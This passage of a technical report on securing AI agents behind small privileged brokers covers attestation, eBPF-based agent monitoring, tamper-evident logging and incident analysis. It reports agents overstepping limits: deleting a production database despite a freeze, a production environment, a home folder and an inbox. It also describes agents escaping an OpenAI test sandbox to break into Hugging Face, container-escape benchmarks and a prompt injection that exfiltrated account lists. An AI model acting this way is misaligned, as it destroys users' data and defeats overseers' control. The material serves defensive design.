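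This is safe only if both forms do the same thing. Zheng and colleagues used Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove this for seven operations. The tool that finds places to use the new operations doesn't need to be proved correct, because the verifier checks all of its output.

Kops leaves the verifier's analysis unchanged but adds 929 lines of trusted code to the kernel, including 487 around the verifier. An error in the code that swaps the two forms could undo the guarantee. The proofs also inherit the verifier's flaws and don't model effects on the processor's cache.

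The seven operations made eBPF programs in small benchmarks about 24% faster on one type of processor and raised the throughput of Cilium, a networking program, by 7%. Zheng and colleagues also used Kops to replace whole Cilium programs with native code, which made Cilium 2.36 times as fast. They had no proof that the native code was equivalent to the programs it replaced, so users would have to trust all of it.

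A broker's designer can use the same method. For example, a new call that tests nginx's configuration and then restarts the server can be defined as two existing calls in a fixed order. The broker can then apply its existing checks to each call, and the auditor only has to review the combination.

### pkexec: small, privileged and wrong for 12 years

Even small privileged programs can contain a serious flaw for years. One example is pkexec, which comes with polkit and runs a command as another user, usually root, if polkit's rules allow it. Any local user can start pkexec, and it runs with root privileges from its first instruction.

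The first version of pkexec, from 2009, contained a flaw that was not public until the security company Qualys described it in January 2022. A program normally receives its own name as its first argument, and pkexec relied on this. But a caller can start a program with an empty argument list. When that happened, pkexec read past the end of the list into the environment variables, which come next in memory, and wrote a value there. An attacker could use this to restore a dangerous environment variable that Linux removes for privileged programs, and so run code as root.

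The source code was public throughout, and many Linux distributions installed pkexec by default. The attack worked before pkexec checked any rule, so even a perfect audit of the polkit rule for alice would not have found it. An agent running as alice could have become root even without permission to restart anything.

This case suggests that an audit record should list the test cases reviewers tried, including a call with no arguments, so the next reviewer can see what they missed. An entry such as "Reviewed by two engineers" is weak evidence. A single case can't show how often small programs go unchecked.

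### What cheaper auditing changes

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. One was in a line of video-processing code that testing tools had run five million times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that about a thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced a 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings.

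Outsiders could check few of these claims at the time, because developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticizes this secrecy and disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

Later evidence shows that the model finds real flaws in well-reviewed code, but the share of useful reports varies a lot between projects. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model's rating suggested. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, analyzed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's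 *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

For large shared programs, cheaper searches for flaws may favor attackers for now, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to confirm each report, write a patch and persuade users to install it. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

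Disclosing a flaw can also help attackers. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. Anyone who delays an update for a month gives attackers plenty of time to build an exploit and use it.

The balance looks better for a designer's own broker, because the designer can confirm a flaw, fix it and install the new version on the same day, without waiting for volunteers or other users. Anthropic reports in its update that companies used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. But the broker still depends on the kernel and systemd, whose patches come from other people. Easier auditing therefore strengthens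 the case for a broker with few dependencies as well as few lines of code.

Someone still has to judge the findings. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, OpenSSL says its developers received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, which led them to publish 43 vulnerabilities. The agent that uses a broker also shouldn't be the broker's only reviewer, because an agent under an attacker's influence could leave out the flaw it plans to use.

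### Proof that the audited version is running

An audit of the broker is worth little if a different program is running under its name. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post, argues that an attacker who replaces a small audited service with a lookalike gains all of that service's access. The usual defense is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded. For the web-server broker, it could work like this:

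1. The auditor builds the broker from the reviewed source and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone who repeats the build should get the same hash.
2. As the server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one before running it and stores that hash in a security chip. Programs can add hashes to the chip's record but can't erase earlier ones.
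3. A separate machine sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number together with its record, so an attacker can't reuse an old reply.
4. The separate machine checks the signature and compares the record with the auditor's hashes. It issues the passwords and keys for the agent's task only if they match.

The hashes have to cover the kernel, the polkit rules and the broker's settings as well as the broker itself. Otherwise someone could widen the agent's rights by editing a rule file without changing the broker's hash.

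Attestation at startup also becomes less informative over time. Unmitigated Risk recommends fresh evidence for each important operation, which helps detect a program replaced since startup. This evidence may not detect an attacker who takes over the running broker through a memory flaw, because the hash of the broker's program file stays the same.

On a rented cloud server, the provider has physical access to the hardware and controls the layer beneath the customer's software. The blogger argues that attestation can't fully protect customers from a determined provider. He is building a product that uses attestation, so this admission is more credible than his general enthusiasm for it.

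### Linking model output to system activity

Once the agent is running, an investigator needs to connect what the model wrote with what the machine did. The harness can record the model's messages and tool calls, but not everything a script does after a tool call starts it. A log of system calls records the script's actions, but not the instruction that led to them.

AgentSight combines both views from outside the agent's code. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to read the agent's messages inside its encryption library, just before the library encrypts them or just after it decrypts them. Other eBPF programs record the processes that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. AgentSight then links a model response to later actions through three clues:

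- **Ancestry:** the agent's process, or one of its descendants, performed the action.
- **Timing:** the action followed the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

AgentSight uses a second language model to read the combined record and assess whether the actions fit the task. In one test, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack.

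This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms. The three clues also suggest a cause without proving it. A script that waits ten seconds before acting falls outside the time window, and one that builds a file name from pieces may avoid the text match. The second model reads text that an attacker may have written, so an injected instruction could mislead it too.

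### Following the agent's influence through files

An agent can affect the machine long after its own processes have ended. It might write a file that an unrelated program reads the next day. Agent-Warden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, present, tracks this by marking processes and files inside the kernel. The agent's first process starts with a mark, which spreads in four ways:

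- A marked process passes the mark to any process it starts.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

A file keeps its mark when it is renamed. In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate monitoring script later caused the file to be read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each setup. Langfuse, which records events inside the agent's application, could not follow the chain once the unrelated program took over. Cui and colleagues designed the chain in advance, so the test shows that the rules work as written but doesn't show whether they would catch an agent trying to avoid them.

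The rules can also mark too much. If nginx reads one file that the agent edited, nginx is marked, and so is every log file it writes afterwards. Any program that reads those logs is then marked too. On a busy server, the marks may eventually cover most of the machine and be of little use to an investigator.

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | 0.4–4.9% on three coding tasks, 2.9% on average | 0.2–3.5% in a test with many short processes and file operations |
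| Coverage | Model messages, processes, files and network connections | Processes and ordinary files |
| Main gaps | Actions by programs the agent didn't start; messages sent through an encryption library it doesn't monitor | Model messages, network connections, memory-mapped files and io_uring; marks disappear when the machine restarts |
| Trusted components | The kernel, its eBPF system, the monitoring program and, for the final assessment, a second language model | The kernel, its eBPF system, the hardware and the program that loads the monitor |

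Both systems add little delay compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. Like other eBPF checks, they are reliable only if the agent lacks root.

Neither AgentSight nor Agent-Warden follows an action through a broker. After `systemctl restart nginx`, the new server process descends from systemd, so AgentSight's filter leaves it out. Agent-Warden doesn't yet track messages between local programs, such as the one from `systemctl` to systemd. Either system can show that the agent ran the command, but not whether systemd accepted the request or what happened next. The broker therefore has to keep its own record of each privileged action.

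### Why the agent must not write its own record

The broker should write the facts in the log from what it observed, and the account the agent runs under should not be able to change them. Otherwise, an attacker can inject an instruction to delete the evidence, and a missing entry no longer proves that nothing happened. Even without an attack, the model may generate a summary saying that a restart succeeded when it failed. The log can include the agent's summary, recorded as a claim.

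The broker should run under a different account from the agent and send each log entry to another machine immediately. It should write one entry before it acts and another afterwards, so a crash between them leaves the first without the second. If it can't write the first entry, it should refuse the call. Otherwise an agent could fill the disk and then act without a record. The broker also has to encode any text that comes from the agent, because a line break inside a `reason` argument could make part of the text look like a separate entry.

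Hashes can reveal later changes. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the broker should regularly send the latest one to a machine that the attacker doesn't control. Unmitigated Risk describes public logs in which several independent witnesses sign the current state, which makes it hard to show different histories to different people. But the operator still chooses what to submit, so these logs can't prove that they contain every action.

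### Two log entries for the same restart

Suppose that an agent restarts nginx and customers then complain about an outage. A typical log might contain this:

```
10:42  agent restarted nginx: success
```

The log entry for the nginx restart doesn't identify the agent, the task or the rule that permitted the restart. "Success" might mean nginx was serving pages again, or only that systemd had accepted the request. If the configuration had changed that morning, an investigator couldn't tell from the entry which version nginx loaded.

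A useful entry needs more detail. In this one, the broker has combined its notes from before and after the restart, and the hashes are shortened:

```
entry       4182
time        2026-11-12 10:42:07 UTC
caller      account web-agent, process 88123 (from the kernel)
task        311, "checkout page is slow", requested by maria
model       message 14, tool call 2, hash 5d1c
request     restart_service(name="nginx")
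decision    allowed by rule 6, policy hash 3b90, grant ends 10:50
broker      version 2.4, hash a417
before      nginx process 4410, configuration hash c2e8
after       nginx process 88140, test page loaded at 10:42:09
previous    hash 91be
```

An entry should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the action on a copy of the server and get the same change. This one does, as long as the organization has kept the matching versions of the broker, policy and configuration. The entry also shows that nginx served a page two seconds after the request, so a longer outage must have had another cause or started later.

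The model's message is stored elsewhere because the conversation may contain customers' data. The hash lets the investigator confirm that nobody has altered the stored copy. The organization has to keep that copy as long as it keeps the log, or an investigator will eventually be able to see what happened but not what the model had read. Even with the full conversation, the investigator can't establish which text led to the restart. The model may have read both maria's request and a line that a visitor planted in the server log, and either could have prompted the call.

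## Finding out why a small interface failed

A good log lets an investigator repeat a harmful action on a copy of the server, but it doesn't show why the interface allowed the action. Asking which assumption of the design was false gives the designer more to fix than concluding that the agent misbehaved, as people often do after an incident. That conclusion may be true, but the next model may misbehave too. The case for a small interface rested on six assumptions: every effect passes through it, less code means fewer flaws, a few calls allow only a few effects, someone audits it against the right specification, nothing behind it gives the agent wider power, and the remaining flaws take too much effort to find.

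### From the damage back to the premise

An investigator can work through four steps:

1. **Name the harmful effect.** This should be a change or a disclosure, such as "the report contained visitors' network addresses". "The agent ignored its instructions" describes behavior, and the same behavior might have done no harm behind a better interface.
2. **Find the call that permitted it.** The investigator starts with the program that had the right to cause the effect and works back to the request that made it act. If a broker was involved, there are two calls to find, the agent's request and the broker's own operation.
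3. **Identify the premise that was false.** There may be more than one.
4. **Ask whether a smaller or better-audited interface would have changed the outcome.** The investigator can test this by sending the recorded requests to a modified interface on a copy of the system.

Suppose the web-server agent, which can check the server's status, read recent log lines and restart the server, writes a fault report that includes visitors' network addresses, and a colleague publishes the report. The agent got the addresses through the log-reading call. The broker worked as specified, so a search for coding errors would find nothing. The designer wrongly assumed that a few calls allow only a few effects, because they thought of the log as a list of errors and overlooked what else it contains. Removing the call would prevent the leak but leave the agent unable to diagnose faults. A better remedy is for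 the broker to blank out the addresses before it returns the lines.

A remedy should also prevent slight variations of the incident. A rule that protects only the file an agent deleted will pass a replay of that incident but leave other files unprotected. The investigator should therefore vary the recorded requests when replaying them. Almost any restriction looks sensible after an incident, so the investigator should also replay a month of harmless requests to see how much useful work the remedy would block.

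### Two breached sandboxes

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their sandbox and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they got out through a package service that had internet access, which OpenAI had provided so that agents could install software without direct access of their own. The agents could use the service's network access, so the premise that nothing behind the interface would give them its own access was false.

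OpenAI's earlier repairs offer some evidence that a smaller interface would not have been enough while the service kept its own route to the internet. On July 5, after the service had failed under heavy use, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI removed a password that many agents shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. After discovering the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first cut off all outgoing connections from these sandboxes and later removed the service from them.

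Better monitoring alone might not have helped either, because there was no rule, written in advance, about which alerts should stop a run. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

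The tests also gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out of the sandbox. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were never solved by any model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that can't finish its task and has no accepted way to give up may spend its remaining time probing the sandbox. This strengthens the case for a call that lets an agent report that it is stuck.

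OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that it did not plan to release. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than 100-fold. That doesn't repair the interface. If one run in ten had led to such an attack, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one in 1,000.

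The other breach involved Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with folders on a user's Mac. The Hacker News reported that the agent ran in a virtual machine that had read and write access to the Mac's whole file system, not only to the folders the user had connected. Accomplish AI, the company that found the problem, estimates that it affected about 500,000 users.

The virtual machine hid the rest of the Mac's files from every account except its own root account, so the safety of the user's files depended on the kernel inside the virtual machine. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the shared file system read-only. The first option is much better, because an agent with read-only access could still copy passwords and keys. If only the connected folders were shared, even an agent with root inside the virtual machine couldn't reach any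 other files through the shared file system.

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, although the latest version runs the agent in the cloud by default. People who choose to run it on their own machine remain exposed. The same article also describes the problem as patched, so the status of local sessions is somewhat unclear.

In both cases, the agent also needed a flaw in software that the designers relied on, which tests the premise that such flaws cost too much to find. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on containers with known weaknesses planted in them. One of Anthropic's Opus models escaped in about half of its runs, and the later Mythos Preview, with a much larger budget, reached the top of the benchmark's scale. Finding new flaws is harder, but according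 to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI's average cost per Linux exploit is $1,279, far below the $20,000 that the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid for one.

### An approved key sent to an unapproved address

An interface can also fail while the sandbox stays intact. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in micro-VMs and keeps the developer's passwords and access keys outside them. When an agent contacts a service such as GitHub, a proxy on the developer's machine adds the real key to the request. The proxy is therefore a broker whose only privilege is using the keys.

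Developers can set up agents with kits made by other people. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that when a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the addresses that could receive the key. On later runs, Docker checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, not the address. If an update to the kit replaced the address with an attacker's, the proxy would send the key there without asking the developer again.

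An ordinary web request through the proxy was enough to disclose a key. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the proxy held the key while the kit chose where to send it. It also shows why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted reused approvals. The developer had approved a service at a particular address, and the approval stayed in force after the address changed.

A smaller interface would have helped only a little. Thirteen built-in services shared the faulty code, so offering fewer would have exposed fewer keys, but each remaining key would have been just as vulnerable. A better audit could have helped more if the auditor had checked whether the developer had approved sending each key to its current address, rather than only whether the developer had approved the service. The two checks give the same result until an address changes. A short test with a worthless key could tell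 them apart. The tester would approve a kit, change its address, run it again and confirm that the proxy refuses.

People were already examining the product. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, had 12 entries for 2026 by mid-November, before this flaw became public. Two entries from October concerned how the software handled credentials. At least three others involved a restriction or check that Docker's software applied once but failed to maintain. In one, a block on certain network traffic disappeared when a background service restarted. In another, a network port could reopen after an operator had closed it.

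An auditor who noticed this pattern might have asked what happens to every other approval on the second run, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The 12 published flaws don't show that Docker Sandboxes is less secure than its competitors, and may partly reflect how closely researchers have examined it.

The log would have made an actual theft hard to investigate. It recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection but not that the proxy had added a key, so the theft would have looked like normal traffic. A broker that handles credentials should record which credential it used, where it sent that credential and which approval it relied on, but not the key itself.

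PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key. It adds that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. The flaw affected version 0.43.0 and later, until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. The new version enforces the addresses approved for each key and treats an approval without an address as missing. PCQuest advises developers to replace any key that might have leaked and to use keys with narrow rights. For example, a key with a low spending limit would reduce the loss if the proxy failed again.

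Many attacks on agents involve sending data to the wrong place. Christodorescu and colleagues classify 11 attacks by the security principles they violated. At least nine violated secure information flow, which governs where data may go and what it may influence. At least four violated least privilege, and at least two violated complete mediation. One attack can violate several principles. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general, but they suggest that counting an agent's rights is not enough without also tracking where its data goes.

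### Deletions that the permissions allowed

Some of the most damaging failures involve neither an attacker nor a software flaw. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent erased his production database, including more than 1,200 records about executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent 11 times, in capital letters, not to make any. The agent had concluded that recreating the tables was the best way to repair a fault in the database's structure, according to @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese summary of Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026).

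The call was a normal database operation that the agent had permission to perform. Access to the live database let the agent erase everything in it, so the premise that a few calls allow only a few effects was false. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's input. According to Docker, the order to change nothing and the observation that deletion would be the cleanest repair both reach the same model, which weighs one against the other. A database enforces its permissions without weighing them, so if Lemkin or Replit had made the agent's account read-only for the freeze, the database would have rejected the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning.

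A reviewer who compared the agent's permissions with the freeze would have seen the conflict at once, whereas an audit of the database software would have found nothing wrong. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which lets an agent experiment without touching live data. Someone still has to apply the finished change to the live database, so that step needs its own safeguards. A broker could back up the database, list the tables the change would delete and wait for a person to approve the change.

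A similar failure occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025, when an engineer used the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Kiro had the permissions of a human operator. According to @IT, it chose to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, and Cost Explorer was unavailable in a region in China for 13 hours. AWS then began requiring a colleague to review any change an AI system makes to production.

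Docker quotes Amazon's response that the cause was "user error, not AI", and argues that this explanation is incomplete. Amazon is partly right, since a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but few engineers would rebuild an entire service to fix a minor bug. Organizations can often give experienced staff wide permissions because they trust those staff not to use most of them, and an agent with the same permissions may not show the same restraint. A smaller interface that let Kiro change the tool's code but not delete its environment would have prevented the outage. Review by a colleague could also have prevented it, if the reviewer had noticed the deletion among the other changes.

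Two personal cases suggest other remedies. In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project, and it ran a deletion command that also included the user's entire home folder. @IT reports that the files were unrecoverable. The agent was supposed to work in the project folder, but its shell could reach everything the user could, and no narrower interface restricted what it did. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have kept the deletion inside that folder.

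In February 2026, according to TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Meta's director of AI safety had to race to stop the agent OpenClaw from deleting her email inbox. An agent that manages email may well need to delete some messages, so removing that right could make it less useful. A broker could move deleted messages to a trash folder for 30 days and allow only 20 deletions an hour. A user who took half an hour to notice the problem would then have at most a few dozen messages to restore.

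Docker sells a sandbox and presents these stories as reasons to use one. Its claims about why the agents acted as they did are hard to check. The diagnosis doesn't depend on those claims, because the permissions would have allowed each deletion whatever the agent's reason.

The procedure can't trace every deletion to a false premise. If a task requires the right to delete customer records, the agent may delete the wrong customer's. It has then misused authority that the designer meant it to have, so the remedy has to be a backup, a delay or a second opinion.

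### Poor configuration or borrowed reach

People who study such incidents disagree about what the incidents have in common. One view, reflected in Amazon's response to the Kiro outage, is that poor configuration causes them. Someone gave the agent too broad a role, shared too many folders or left live data where the agent could change it. On this view, the small interface is sound, and administrators mainly need safer default settings and regular checks.

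The opposing view is that any permitted service extends what the agent can reach. Docker's *17,600 Actions* lists "A permitted service becomes an escape path" as a separate type of failure. It recommends offering the narrowest interface for each operation, limiting access by task and destination, and watching for uses that don't fit the service's purpose. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it, because a broker is useful only if it can do something the agent can't. An attacker who controls the broker gains that ability, even if every setting is correct.

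The best reply from the configuration side is that configuration also determines what a service can reach. A package service can hold a fixed collection of approved software and have no internet connection, while a separate machine adds new packages after someone has checked them. An agent that took over this service could interfere with other users of the packages, but it couldn't use the service to reach the internet.

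Those who blame borrowed reach can answer that, with this setting, a task will sooner or later need a package that isn't in the collection, and someone will be tempted to reconnect the service. They can also point out that in early July OpenAI's engineers corrected the settings they knew were wrong, but agents got out through a flaw that nobody at the company knew about. Oren Yomtov, the Accomplish AI researcher who described the Cowork problem, similarly argues that patching leaves users "structurally one bug behind".

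One way to classify a case is to ask whether the agent could still have done its job under settings that would have prevented the harm. For Cowork, Replit and Kiro, it probably could have, so poor configuration is a fair description. The package service is harder to classify. A fixed collection of packages would have been enough for tests that use only well-known software, but other tests need arbitrary packages, and for those the borrowed reach was part of what made the service useful. The Docker Sandboxes flaw fits neither description well, because the developer had approved the correct address and the proxy's code failed to enforce it.

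It is safer for a designer to start from the argument that an agent can borrow the rights of the services it calls, because that argument doesn't depend on knowing every flaw in advance. It is a reason to reduce each service's own rights before writing more rules about what the agent may ask the service to do. Good configuration then limits what the agent can borrow.

OpenAI's related lesson from its incident is that organizations need several controls that don't depend on one another. If two independent controls each fail in 1% of attacks, both fail in one attack out of 10,000. But if both rely on the same package service, one flaw in that service can defeat both, and the combined failure rate may be close to 1%. OpenAI also warns that a series of unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap that no single change would have caused. An investigator should therefore look at recent changes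 to every service behind the interface, even if nobody has changed the agent's own permissions.

### Cases, false premises and remedies

Several of these incidents had more than one cause. The table lists the false assumption that best explains each outcome and the change most likely to have prevented or limited the harm.

| Case | False premise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nothing behind the interface lends the agent wider power | A package service with no internet access, and a written rule for stopping a run after an alert |
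| Claude Cowork, July 2026 | Nothing behind the interface lends the agent wider power | Sharing only the folders that the user has connected |
| Docker Sandboxes, patched November 2026 | Someone audits the interface against the right specification | Checking a key's destination on every request, and logging each use of a key |
| Replit, July 2025 | A few calls allow only a few effects | Separate development and production databases, and read-only access during a freeze |
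| Amazon Kiro, December 2025 | A few calls allow only a few effects | A role that can't delete the production environment |
| Claude Code and the home folder, December 2025 | Every effect passes through the interface | A sandbox limited to the project folder |
| OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026 | A few calls allow only a few effects | A limit on deletions, and a trash folder from which the user can restore messages |
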